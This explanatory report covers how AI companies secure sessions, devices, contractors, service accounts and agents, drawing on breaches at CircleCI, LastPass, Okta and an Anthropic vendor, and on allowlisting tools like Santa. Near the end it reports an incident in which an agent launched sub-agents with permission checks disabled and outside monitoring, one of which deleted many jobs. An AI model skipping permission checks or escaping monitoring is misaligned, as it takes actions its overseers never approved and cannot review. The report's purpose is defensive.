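- It cut the number of employees with access to production systems and required extra authentication from those who kept it, so that a stolen session alone would no longer be enough.
- It added alerts for the pattern of activity it had seen.
- It replaced the credentials that the attacker might have taken, and planned to trust sessions less and make permissions more temporary.

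CircleCI also refused to blame the engineer, describing the breach as a failure of its systems. That seems right, since the malware got past its antivirus software and the engineer had used the second factor as required. The files that CircleCI told customers to look for included a Mac application named PTX.app, which application allowlisting might have blocked.

### Testing the remedies

An attacker with malware on an employee's laptop can copy the session token and replay it from their own computer, as happened at CircleCI, or work through the laptop itself. Most remedies work well against only one of these methods. The table below is inferred from how each remedy works.

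| Remedy | Token replayed from another machine | Malware still on the managed laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Short sessions | Limits how long the token works | Little help: the malware waits for the next sign-in |
| Network source policy | Blocks the replay unless the attacker can use an approved address | No help: the traffic comes from the laptop's usual address |
| Device certificate required on every connection | Blocks the replay if the key can't be copied | No help: the laptop signs as usual |
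| Fresh second factor for sensitive actions | Blocks those actions | Helps in part: the malware has to wait until the employee approves something |
| Session bound to a hardware key | Limits the token to minutes | No help while the malware is active |

If CircleCI's engineer had needed to sign in again every 12 hours, the cookie stolen on December 16 would have stopped working long before December 22, but the malware could have stolen the next cookie too. A short session also fails if the attacker can use it to create longer-lasting credentials, such as the production tokens that this engineer was allowed to issue. The company therefore also has to limit the lifetime of those tokens or require a fresh second factor to create them.

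**Network source policies** allow requests only from approved network addresses, such as those of the company's offices or VPN. Anthropic has disclosed using both session limits and source policies. The attacker at CircleCI connected through Mullvad, a commercial VPN, and through several data-centre companies, so a strict source policy on the affected systems would probably have blocked those connections. A rule based on the user's country or city is weaker because an attacker can choose a VPN server in the same area.

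A source policy makes an approved address one more condition for access, so it isn't a return to trusting the office network. But employees at home or in hotels have to send their traffic through a company gateway, which brings back some of the inconvenience that BeyondCorp removed.

If a gateway requires the laptop's certificate on every connection, an attacker can't use a stolen session cookie from another computer, because that computer can't sign the gateway's challenge. The cookie can still work on services that check the device only at sign-in, such as third-party SAML applications in Google's Context-Aware Access. CircleCI, where an attacker used a stolen session, didn't describe a device check on that session.

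### How session binding works

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) is a web standard in development that lets an ordinary website tie a session to the computer where it began. Google's engineers wrote the draft, and Microsoft helped with the design. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) says that malware on any operating system can read the files and memory where the browser keeps its cookies. Google's engineers had concluded that software alone couldn't keep cookies safe, so DBSC makes cookies expire quickly instead of trying to prevent their theft.

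W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials explainer*, from the web's main standards body, describes the steps:

1. When the employee signs in, the website asks the browser to start a bound session.
2. The browser creates a new key pair for this session, with the private key in the laptop's security chip, and sends the website the public key and a signed challenge.
3. The website issues a cookie that expires soon. In the explainer's example it lasts ten minutes.
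4. When the cookie has expired, the browser holds the next request, signs a challenge from the website, and receives a new cookie.

Suppose the website issues a cookie at 10:00 and malware copies it at 10:04. The attacker can use the copy elsewhere until 10:10, after which the website requires a signature that only the chip in the employee's laptop can make. Six minutes may be enough to download some documents or create another credential, so binding works best with a new second-factor check for sensitive actions.

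Signing every request would close even this gap, but TPMs are slow. In Chrome's tests, a signature typically took 200 milliseconds, and the slowest 5 percent took 600 or more. Short-lived cookies let one signature cover many requests. They also let a company adopt DBSC without rewriting its website, since only the sign-in system and one new refresh address have to handle keys.

DBSC doesn't replace the device certificate. The browser creates a separate key for each session and sends no attestation, which protects people's privacy on the open web but prevents a website from using DBSC to tell whether a laptop is managed. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025) states that the protocol gives no guarantee about which device holds a session or what condition that device is in. A company still has to establish both at sign-in, then use DBSC to keep the session on the same machine.

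### How far DBSC had spread by late 2026

DBSC was in use by late 2026, but mostly in Chrome. Google released it for Chrome on Windows early that year (its posts give the version as either 145 or 146). On May 28, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), it became generally available in Chrome on Windows for Google accounts, including Google Workspace accounts. It is on by default, and administrators can't turn it off. They can combine it with context-aware access and see in the audit logs when the browser binds a session.

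Chrome began supporting device-bound sessions on Macs in version 147, and the feature spread gradually. In *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, Helme found that his Mac was in a comparison group for which Google had switched off the service that creates the hardware keys. His browser ignored the website's offer to bind the session and gave no error message. In August, Clubic's *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session* reported that Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi, which share Chrome's underlying code, had announced no timetable for supporting it.

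Websites also have to add support, and few had done so. Report URI, a web-security service that Helme works on, began offering DBSC at every login on September 1, and about three weeks later 67.7 percent of its active sessions were bound (Helme, 2026, *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*). Its users are mostly security staff and developers, so the share may well differ elsewhere. Microsoft's support for websites built with its .NET software was still experimental that month (Lock, 2026, *Experimental support for Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in ASP.NET Core*). In November, the web-hosting company Vercel was rolling DBSC out slowly because outside applications that connect to user accounts had needed special handling (Help Net Security, 2026, *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews*).

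There is little evidence on how well this protection works. Ackerman and colleagues wrote that Google had seen a significant reduction in session theft among protected sessions, but gave no figures. The mechanism gives good reason to expect a reduction, but a company can't predict from it how large the reduction will be or how quickly thieves will change their methods.

DBSC would leave an AI company with two gaps to deal with. First, if a browser or laptop doesn't support DBSC, the website normally falls back to ordinary cookies. This suits a public website but leaves an employee's session as easy to steal as before. A company that chooses its employees' laptops and browsers could instead have its most sensitive systems refuse sessions that aren't bound to a device. Second, DBSC protects browser cookies, but researchers also use command-line tools that store their own tokens. Vercel was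 working on a related method, Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession, for its command-line tool.

### Why binding can't stop malware on the same laptop

The security chip prevents the private key from being copied, but it has to produce signatures whenever the browser needs them. On many operating systems, other programs running under the employee's account can request signatures too. W3C's explainer warns that malware can therefore use the chip as a "signing oracle", getting valid signatures without obtaining the key. Instead of requesting signatures, malware can take each new cookie after the browser has refreshed it, or send its requests through the browser.

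The server has no good way to detect this from the signature, because the challenge is fresh, the key is correct, and the request comes from the right laptop at its usual address. Stronger proof of the device's identity doesn't help, since the request does come from the managed device. The server has to distinguish requests started by the employee from those started by the malware, and none of these keys makes that possible.

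Binding still makes the attack harder. The attacker has to keep malware running on the laptop and work through it, which gives EDR software more chances to detect the attack. The attacker also loses access when the laptop is off or the company isolates it. A thief with an ordinary cookie has neither problem and can sell the cookie to someone else.

The attacker's access should also end soon after the company removes the malware, but only if the laptop was clean when the session began. Malware that controls the browser at that moment can bind the session to its own key, which lets the attacker keep using the session from elsewhere after the cleanup. Single sign-on makes this easier because an employee who has already signed in can often open another application without a password. Malware can use this to quietly start a new session there and supply its own key.

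For single sign-on, the draft standard has the application accept only the key that the sign-in system already uses for that employee's session. A proposed extension for companies, DBSC(E), would link each new session key to a device key that existed before the malware arrived. In April 2026, Ackerman and colleagues listed both protections as work in progress. Until a company has them, it should not only remove the malware from an infected laptop but also end all of the employee's sessions, cancel any tokens created through them, and revoke the device certificate if its key could have been copied.

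## Personal devices, contractors and automated accounts

Device certificates protect only the systems that require them. At any large company, some systems don't, some people need access without a company laptop, and many programs run in data centres without a laptop. An attacker who finds one of these routes can bypass the device check.

### How the block works and what escapes it

Companies can block unmanaged devices most conveniently at single sign-on, where the sign-in system can check for a device certificate along with the password and second factor. A home PC has no certificate, so the system rejects it. One rule covers every application connected to single sign-on, and a gateway can repeat the check in front of the most sensitive ones.

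Several kinds of access commonly fall outside this rule, including access with an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request to show that it is allowed to use the service.

| Way around the rule | Why the device check doesn't apply | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Application outside single sign-on | It has its own password page and doesn't use the company's sign-in system | Connect it, then turn off its own password page |
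| Older protocol, such as those some mail programs use | The program sends a username and password, and the protocol has no step for a certificate | Turn the protocol off |
| Emergency account | Administrators exempt it so that they can get in when the sign-in system or its rules fail | Keep its credentials offline and raise an alarm at every use |
| Vendor platform | Another firm runs it and decides who may sign in | Set sign-in requirements in the contract and limit what the platform can reach |
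| API key | The service accepts anyone who sends the key | Limit where the key works, what it reaches and how long it lasts |

Companies often connect an application to single sign-on but leave its old password page working, so a stolen password still works from any computer. An administrator can find these pages by trying each application from a personal laptop. Applications that employees signed up for on their own are harder to find because IT has no list of them, but expense claims and sign-up emails can help.

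A company creates this coverage gap on purpose for emergency accounts, because a faulty trust rule can lock out even the people who would have to fix it. A sensible arrangement is to keep two or three such accounts, store their security keys in a safe, and never use the accounts for daily work.

### Four ways to admit someone without a company laptop

Contractors, outside auditors and employees who want to read email on their own phones all need some access. The company can give them a laptop, or it can manage only part of what they use. The table compares these options and uses "host" to mean the physical device in front of the person.

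| Option | What the company controls | What malware on the host could still see or do |
|---|---|---|
| Company laptop | The whole device, including which programs run | Anything the user can, if it gets past allowlisting and EDR |
| Work profile on a phone | The work apps and their data, which it can erase separately | Little from an ordinary personal app; everything if it takes over the operating system |
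| Virtual desktop | The remote computer, but not the host | Record the screen and keystrokes, and type commands while a session is open |
| Managed browser | The browser's settings, extensions, downloads and copying | Record the screen and keystrokes, and possibly steal cookies and page contents |

Issuing a laptop gives the company the most control and is the only option that lets it use application allowlisting on the host. It is also the slowest and most expensive, and it can seem excessive for someone who needs one application for two weeks.

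A work profile relies on the phone's operating system to keep work apps separate from personal ones. The company can require a screen lock and stop people from copying text out of the profile, but it doesn't manage the personal apps. This separation is fairly strong because phones run each app in its own compartment by default, but it fails if an attacker takes over the operating system. It therefore makes sense that Google gives these phones less sensitive data than fully managed ones.

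A virtual desktop is a computer in a data centre that the user operates through a window on their own machine. The window shows pictures of the remote screen and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. If the company turns off shared drives, printing and the clipboard, files stay in the data centre, but malware on the user's machine can still capture whatever the user looks at. A virtual desktop therefore protects model weights much better than research ideas, because nobody can take terabytes of weights out as screenshots, while an algorithmic insight may fit on one screen.

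A rule that admits only managed devices can also admit someone using a virtual desktop from an infected home PC. The gateway receives the virtual desktop's certificate and device posture, both of which may be in good order, but nothing about the PC. The company can avoid this by putting virtual desktops opened from unmanaged hosts in a lower trust tier.

Managed browsers are cheaper and easier to use, but they protect less. The browser decrypts each page on the person's own computer, where malware running under the same account may be able to read the browser's files and memory. Some products check the computer's device posture first, but an attacker who controls the computer can falsify the result. A managed browser mainly prevents honest mistakes, such as saving a confidential document to a personal folder. For an AI company, it seems suitable for low-sensitivity applications but not for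 source code.

### LastPass in 2022: a home computer that could open the company's vault

LastPass makes a password manager, which stores passwords in an encrypted vault that the user opens with a master password. In August 2022, an attacker compromised a software engineer's company laptop and stole source code and technical documents. The attacker still lacked the keys to LastPass's cloud backups, and only four engineers had access to those keys.

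According to the account LastPass published in early 2023, the attacker targeted the home computer of one of the four engineers. A media program on the computer had a security flaw, which the attacker used to install a keylogger, malware that records what someone types. It captured the engineer's master password. The engineer used a second factor, but the attacker still got into the company vault and exported its contents, including the keys for the backups. The attacker then copied backups of customers' vaults, in which the passwords were encrypted but the website addresses were not.

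LastPass did not restrict its company vault to managed devices. If it had, the attacker could still have learned the master password but couldn't have used it from the home computer. The restriction would have cost little, since only four people held these keys and LastPass could have given each of them a laptop for this work alone.

The backup keys also weren't restricted to the engineer's computer, so the attacker could use them without it. LastPass later helped the engineer secure their home network. That was reasonable for one person, but a company can't do it for its whole staff.

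### Okta in 2023: a personal profile on a managed laptop

Okta sells sign-in systems to other companies. From September 28 to October 17, 2023, an attacker had access to its customer support system and viewed files belonging to 134 customers. Some of the files were recordings of browser activity that customers had uploaded to help Okta diagnose faults, and they contained session tokens. The attacker used the tokens to take over sessions at five customers.

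The attacker logged in with the password of a service account that could view and update support cases. Okta's investigation found that an employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on an Okta-managed laptop, and that the service account's username and password had been saved in that personal Google account. Okta thought the most likely explanation was that someone had compromised the employee's personal account or a personal device.

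Disk encryption, up-to-date patches and the absence of malware would not have stopped the password from leaving Okta's managed laptop, because it left through the browser's ordinary saving feature. Okta had no browser policy blocking personal profiles on managed laptops, and added one afterwards. A company needs rules that stop managed laptops from sending its secrets to personal accounts, as well as rules that stop personal computers from opening those secrets, which was possible at LastPass.

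The mistake was far more damaging because the password belonged to a service account. An employee's stolen password should fail without a second factor and a managed device, but the service account's password was enough on its own. Okta also took two weeks to find the suspicious downloads, because its investigators first looked for people opening files through support cases. The attacker had gone directly to a list of files, which produced a different kind of log entry.

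### The API key at Anthropic's vendors in April 2026

Data-labelling vendors supply people who write and rate model answers for training. In April 2026, a few contractors at such vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is about the document in which Anthropic disclosed the incident. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organizations because it could find and exploit software flaws.

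The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the fullest timeline. The access path stayed open for several weeks, and contractors could use Mythos Preview through it for about two of them. The model ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological content. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the path the same day. The contractors used models outside their assigned work, but they didn't take model weights, reach customer data or breach the company's core networks.

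The 90 minutes show that the response was quick, but not that detection was. Without the tip, the access might have gone on for longer. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs and thinks the risk was low. The commentator agrees that a biological weapons plot is unlikely and worries more about distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another.

A device rule for employees wouldn't have helped much, because the contractors used a valid key through a vendor's environment. Restricting the key to the platform's own network addresses might not have stopped them either, for the same reason. A key that worked only with the models needed for the assigned work would have prevented them from using Mythos Preview.

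The same platforms had a much larger coverage gap. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, roughly 50,000 people used them to exchange about 133 million messages with models whose biological classifiers were off. A flag meant for internal use had turned off both the classifiers and the logging of suspicious requests. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. Its later review of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse. Checking the contractors' computers would not have caught the mistake, because the system itself had given them an exemption intended for insiders.

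### Did the press report the same incident?

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (April 21, 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. According to Fortune (2026), one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and the group guessed the model's online location partly from information stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reported that hackers had reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a compromised open-source tool.

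Several details match Anthropic's later disclosure:

- Both accounts involve contractors, a vendor's environment and unauthorized use of Mythos Preview in April.
- The Bloomberg article came out two weeks after the model's announcement, which fits the roughly two weeks that Mythos Preview was available through the stolen key.
- Anthropic learned of the access from outside, and a reporter's questions could have been the tip.
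- The forum group had used other unreleased Anthropic models before, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, and the stolen key also worked for more than one model.

Other details fit less well. The press described one contractor sharing access with outsiders, whereas Anthropic described a few contractors at more than one vendor. The press emphasized a guessed web address, while Anthropic described a software flaw and a key. These could be parts of the same method, because someone who guessed the address should still have needed a key. The forum group also reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published, which is hard to reconcile with containment within 90 minutes of a tip unless the tip came at about that time or Bloomberg's information was slightly out of date.

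At the time, Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the vendor's environment. It seems more likely that people were describing one incident from different sides, since two separate breaches of the same model, both through vendors and in the same few weeks, would be a considerable coincidence.

### When a managed laptop is in the wrong hands

A laptop issued to a remote worker may be used by someone other than the person the company believes it hired. North Korean workers have done this many times by applying for remote jobs under stolen or borrowed American identities. The employer ships the laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice, the host, keeps it switched on and connected so that the worker can operate it from abroad. The wages go to North Korea, and the worker gets an employee's access.

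The best-known host is Christina Chapman of Arizona. A US court sentenced her to 102 months in prison in July 2025. According to the Justice Department, her scheme helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops from her home, and she had labelled each one with the company and stolen identity it was linked to. She had also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

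In a case announced in June 2025, federal prosecutors in Massachusetts said another group of hosts had connected the laptops to KVM switches, which let someone operate a computer's keyboard, screen and mouse remotely. The scheme reached more than 100 US companies, according to prosecutors. They said a conspirator abroad took technical data from one of them, a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

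Such a laptop can pass every check described earlier. The company enrolled it, so its certificate and attestation are genuine. Its patches are current, and it connects from a home in the right country. The worker knows the password because the company issued it to them. Even a security key may not help, since the host can plug it in and touch it when the worker asks.

Application allowlisting can block remote-desktop software, but it can't stop the person hosting the laptop from using a KVM switch, because the laptop treats the switch as an ordinary keyboard, mouse and screen. A company can look for the hardware identifiers of known switches, though an attacker may be able to change them. It can also look for several employees' laptops on one home connection, or for an employee who always asks for deliveries to a new address.

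The most direct remedy is to require new employees to collect their laptops in person and show identification, and to repeat the check before giving anyone access to weights or source code. This is easy for staff who come to an office but harder for contractors hired through a vendor. For those contractors, an AI company would depend on the vendor's own checks, which Anthropic found weak at many of the vendors on its feedback platforms.

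### Checking a program that has no device

Much of the activity inside an AI company doesn't involve an employee's computer. Training jobs read data, backup programs copy files, and services call one another thousands of times a second. These programs traditionally use service accounts with a password or key stored in a file. Anyone who obtains the password can use the account, as happened at Okta. Device rules may not cover these accounts, as with calls to Google's APIs, so a company needs another way to check them.

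Workload identity is the nearest equivalent of a device certificate. A workload is a running program, and the platform it runs on vouches for it:

1. A cloud platform starts a training job and records which job it is, which project it belongs to and which account it may use.
2. The job asks the platform for proof of its identity. The platform signs a short statement containing these facts.
3. The job sends the statement to the service that issues credentials, which checks the platform's signature and looks up what this job may do.
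4. If the rules allow it, the job receives a credential that works only for the data it needs and expires soon, perhaps in an hour.
5. When the credential expires, the job repeats the process.

The program's code doesn't need to contain a long-lasting password, which an employee could copy or a browser could save. A stolen temporary credential soon stops working. The platform can also refuse to confirm the program's identity when it runs somewhere else, such as on an attacker's computer.

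This method has the same basic limit as a laptop's security chip, because malware inside the job can request new credentials for as long as the job runs. Anyone who can change the job's code, or start a new job under the same identity, also gets the job's access. A company therefore has to restrict who can do either at least as strictly as it restricts access to the data.

Short key lifetimes also help less if the original flaw isn't fixed. Suppose the key at Anthropic's vendors had expired every hour. The contractors would have lost access after an hour if their method worked only once, but they could have kept getting new keys if the platform's flaw let them repeat it.

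### Standing access and Anthropic's changes

Standing access is permission that an account has all the time, even when it doesn't need it. A backup program that copies model weights for ten minutes each night might be able to read them all day, so an attacker who takes it over at noon can start reading them immediately. The company could instead grant the permission when the backup starts and remove it when the backup ends, so that the account can't read the weights for the other 23 hours and 50 minutes or so of the day.

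Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April. The company started it because its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its older access controls and monitoring, and because Mythos had become a likely target for well-funded attackers. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data, required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

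These three changes work at different points in an attack. If an attacker controls one program in a cluster, that program may have no standing access to the weights, and another service may reject its requests because it has the wrong identity. An attacker who gets the weights anyway still needs a permitted way to send them out. Anthropic didn't report how many accounts it removed or how many still have standing access, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

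Privileged cloud accounts, whether used by people or programs, need tighter limits than other accounts. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's Risk Report lists hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud identities, along with device authorization and network source policies. An hour is still long enough to do damage with an account that has broad permissions.

### Agents that run in the cloud

An AI agent in the cloud also has no device, and it is harder to restrict than a backup program. The backup program does the same thing every night, so an engineer can list its permissions in advance. An agent chooses its own steps, and the same agent might fix a bug in the morning and rearrange a training cluster in the afternoon. Giving it every permission it might need produces exactly the kind of standing access that Anthropic was trying to reduce. (Agents on an employee's own laptop raise a different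 problem, because they may be able to use whatever that employee can.)

A service that receives a request from an agent should identify both the agent and the person, if any, it is working for. If the agent uses an employee's credentials, the logs record the agent's actions as the employee's, and nobody can revoke the agent's access without also revoking the employee's. A better design gives the agent its own workload identity and a short-lived credential that names the employee. The service then allows only actions that both the agent and the employee are permitted to take, and only for the current task.

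Standards for identifying and authorizing AI agents are at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. The center proposed a project to test existing standards on agents, including OAuth, which lets one program act for a user with limited permissions, and SPIFFE, which gives workloads identities. It also asked the public how to identify agents, limit their authority and trace their actions to a responsible person. The paper doesn't set requirements that companies could apply to their agents.

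Agents also shouldn't hold keys they don't need to see. Anthropic now asks outside organizations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to run those tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and to keep the API keys outside it. For example, a small program outside the sandbox could add the key to each permitted request, so the agent could use the model but couldn't copy the key or use it elsewhere. A fault in that program could still let the agent send requests it shouldn't, so the program needs its own limits.

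An incident at Anthropic shows why identity and monitoring have to cover every agent. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and none of them were under automated monitoring. Staff discovered this when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A credential limited to the agent's own jobs would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent intended. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks, but its offline monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive clusters.

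## How application allowlisting decides what may run

Application allowlisting software checks each program that tries to start on a laptop and either allows or blocks it. Santa, an open-source allowlisting program for Macs, is a good example because its documentation gives the exact order in which it checks its rules. Google created Santa in 2014, and North Pole Security, founded in 2024, now maintains it. According to North Pole Security, Google archived its own copy in February 2025 and directed users to the company's version.

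### One launch on a researcher's Mac

Suppose a researcher opens a code editor on a Mac that runs Santa:

1. The request to start the editor reaches the kernel, the core of macOS. The kernel pauses the launch, sets a deadline and asks Santa for a decision.
2. Santa identifies the file. It can use the file's hash, a fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and the developer's digital signature, if the file has one.
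3. Santa looks for a matching rule, starting with the most specific type, and stops at the first match.
4. If no rule matches, Santa checks a few broader conditions, such as whether the file is in a folder that the company has approved or blocked.
5. If that doesn't settle the matter either, the result depends on Santa's mode. Monitor mode allows the unknown program, and lockdown mode blocks it.
6. Santa sends its answer to the kernel, which starts the editor or refuses to. Santa also logs the launch, and if it blocks the editor it can show the researcher a message explaining what happened.

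Santa remembers that it allowed a program, so later launches are faster.

The pause can't last long. In *Endpoint Security Framework deadline*, a discussion on Apple's forum, a developer reported a 15-second deadline for a similar request. An Apple engineer replied that security software should aim to answer in under a tenth of a second. If it is slower, requests can pile up until macOS shuts the software down, and an attacker could cause this backlog deliberately. A company could protect itself by lowering a laptop's trust tier when Santa stops running, much as Google does when a device stops reporting.

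### Which rule wins

North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization* gives the order of Santa's five rule types:

1. **CDHash** matches one signed version of a program, using a fingerprint of its signed code.
2. **Binary** matches one exact file by its SHA-256 hash.
3. **Signing ID** matches one program from one developer, in any version.
4. **Certificate** matches everything signed with one signing certificate.
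5. **Team ID** matches everything from one Apple developer account, whichever certificate the developer used.

A company can use this order to make exceptions. It can use a Team ID rule to approve everything from a publisher, then a Signing ID rule to block that publisher's file-sharing program. It can also block the publisher and approve only the file-sharing program. According to North Pole Security's *Santa*, administrators can't block the certificate behind the core parts of macOS, so a bad rule can't stop the operating system from running.

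App Control for Business, Microsoft's equivalent for Windows, checks all block rules before any allow rules. According to Microsoft's *App Control Admin Tips & Known Issues*, a file that matches a block rule can't run, even if a more specific rule allows it. If no explicit rule matches, App Control blocks the file unless the company has chosen to allow files that a trusted installer put on the device or that Microsoft's cloud reputation service considers safe.

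On Linux, fapolicyd (the File Access Policy Daemon) intercepts attempts to open or run files. It relies mainly on a database of trusted files, which it fills from the records of the package manager, the tool that installs and updates software. Red Hat's *Blocking and allowing applications by using fapolicyd* demonstrates this with `ls`, the standard command for listing files. If a user copies `ls` to a temporary folder and runs the copy, fapolicyd blocks it even though the two files are identical, because the database entry covers the original in its usual location.

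| | Santa | App Control for Business | fapolicyd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | macOS | Windows | Linux |
| Order of rules | Most specific type first | All block rules, then allow rules | Numbered order, which administrators can change |
| Main ways to approve many files at once | Developer signatures | Developer signatures and trusted installers | Package manager records |
| Name of the trial mode | Monitor | Audit | Permissive |

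By default, fapolicyd doesn't check whether a trusted file's contents have changed. Administrators can make it compare hashes, which Red Hat describes as more secure but slower. Oracle's *About the Trust Database* advises against any integrity checking because it increases the risk that the system will lock up. Without integrity checking, an attacker who can overwrite a program in a trusted location can bypass the protection, though overwriting one normally takes administrator rights. A company that gives its researchers those rights on their Linux machines would have good reason to test the hash check despite Oracle's advice.

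### What an attacker needs to satisfy a rule

Rules that still match a program after it updates are easier to maintain, but they also allow files that nobody at the company has seen. The last column below is mostly an inference from how the rules work.

| Rule type | When the program updates | What an attacker must obtain |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | The new version no longer matches and needs a new approval | Approval for the malicious file, since making another file with the same hash isn't practical |
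| Signing certificate | The new version matches unless the developer has changed certificates | The private key that goes with the certificate |
| Developer identity | The new version matches, even if the developer has changed certificates | Any valid signing key for that developer's account |
| Path | The new version matches if it is in the same folder | Permission to write to the folder |
| Trusted installer | The new version matches if the same tool installs it | Control over what the tool installs |

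An attacker can also avoid the problem entirely by taking over a program that a rule already approves.

Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) favour combining hashes with signatures in NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* ("whitelisting" is an older name for allowlisting). They consider a path rule very weak on its own because any malicious file in the folder can run, but stronger if only administrators can change the folder. They reject using filename rules alone because an attacker can give malware the name of a common program.

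Rules based on a developer's identity also allow old versions with known security flaws, so an attacker could bring in an outdated but genuine copy of an approved program and exploit it. Santa can reduce this risk with a conditional rule, such as one that allows a browser only if its developer signed it after a certain date. Hash rules have the same problem unless the company deletes the hashes of old versions.

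Trusted installers save the most work. A company that distributes software through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, can have App Control approve whatever Intune installs, as described in Microsoft's *Manage approved apps for Windows devices with App Control for Business policy*. This also makes Intune a much better target, because someone who takes over an Intune administrator's account could send malware to every laptop, and App Control might approve it. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that compromising a trusted entity can compromise every machine that relies on it.

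Sedgewick and colleagues list reputation services as one way to handle new or changed files, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing application control* (2025) does not count a cloud reputation check as application control, the centre's term for allowlisting. The stricter position makes more sense for laptops that can reach model weights, because a reputation service estimates whether a file is safe, and attackers who build malware for a single target can test it against such services first. Microsoft advises companies not to depend on its own reputation service for important programs.

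### Four files, five rules

The table below shows what would happen to four files in lockdown mode if the company had only the rule named at the top of each column. A trusted installer put the editor in a protected folder. The thief has stolen the signing key of the editor's developer.

| File | Editor's hash | Developer's certificate | Developer identity | Protected folder | Trusted installer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
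| Approved editor | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Editor's next version | Blocked | Runs if the certificate is the same | Runs | Runs if it is in the folder | Runs if the tool installs it |
| Unsigned tool that a researcher has just compiled | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Malware signed by the thief | Blocked | Runs | Runs | Blocked | Blocked |

Only the hash rule depends entirely on the file's contents. It blocks the malware, but it also blocks a legitimate update, which may well fix a security flaw. None of the five rules allows the malware to run if the certificate belongs to a developer the company has never approved.

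A narrower rule that allows only the editor's Signing ID may not stop someone who has stolen its developer's signing key. Developers choose their own Signing IDs, so the thief can give malware the same one as the editor. The rule will still block the developer's other products.

Santa doesn't check whether a certificate has expired or whether the issuer has revoked it, so its allow rule keeps matching until the company changes it. macOS has its own protections.

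The order in which Santa checks rules matters in that emergency. If the company approved the editor by Signing ID and now adds a rule to block the stolen certificate, Santa checks the Signing ID first. The allow rule therefore applies, and the malware still runs if the thief has copied the editor's Signing ID. The company has to delete the Signing ID rule as well. It can then approve the genuine version by hash, which Santa checks before Signing IDs and certificates, so researchers can keep using the editor.

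In App Control, the certificate block would take effect immediately, even if allow rules existed. But it would also block the genuine editor if the developer had signed it with the same certificate. App Control's rule order is safer when an administrator is in a hurry, while Santa's makes it easier to keep people working during the cleanup.

### Moving from monitor mode to lockdown

Santa runs in monitor mode by default, which allows every program except those that a rule blocks. Monitor mode records what people run, but it also lets new malware start. Sedgewick and colleagues describe the equivalent mode in other products as "strictly informative". A company that says it has installed allowlisting software may therefore not be blocking unknown programs yet.

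A company that turned on lockdown everywhere on the first day would block hundreds of harmless programs that its administrators had never heard of. It can make the change gradually instead:

1. Install Santa in monitor mode and collect launches from all the Macs for several weeks, including at least one round of software updates.
2. Group the launches by developer and program. Write broad rules for widely used software from trusted developers, and narrow ones for everything else.
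3. Compare the rules with new launches to see what lockdown would have blocked.
4. Turn on lockdown for a small group, such as the IT department, and correct the rules that cause trouble.
5. Extend lockdown to other groups, leaving the teams with the most unusual software until late.
6. Keep updating the rules, and put new Macs into lockdown from the start.

Figma, which makes design software, did this in about three months. sysdesign-wiki's *Rolling Out Santa Without Freezing Productivity* (2026), which summarizes the company's account, reports that Santa ended up on all of Figma's laptops with about 150 company-wide rules. Figma also had around 80,000 hash rules that it generated from software packages, and the median employee had three personal rules. A company that wants the precision of hash rules has to automate them, because nobody could maintain 80,000 by hand.

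If launches are collected from laptops already in use and one of them is infected, the malware will appear in the data and someone may approve it. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend building the list from a clean machine that no one has used, but such a machine wouldn't have the programs that researchers installed for themselves. A reasonable compromise is to scan the laptops for malware first and have someone examine every program that appears on only a few of them.

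Trial modes can also miss problems. Microsoft warns that App Control may make some scripts run with fewer privileges even in audit mode. App Control also skips one check on certain Windows components until enforcement begins, so an application could work throughout the trial and then fail. Companies therefore need to start enforcement with a small group, even when the trial logs look fine. Sedgewick and colleagues add that a product is probably unsuitable if a company has to turn it off to install security updates.

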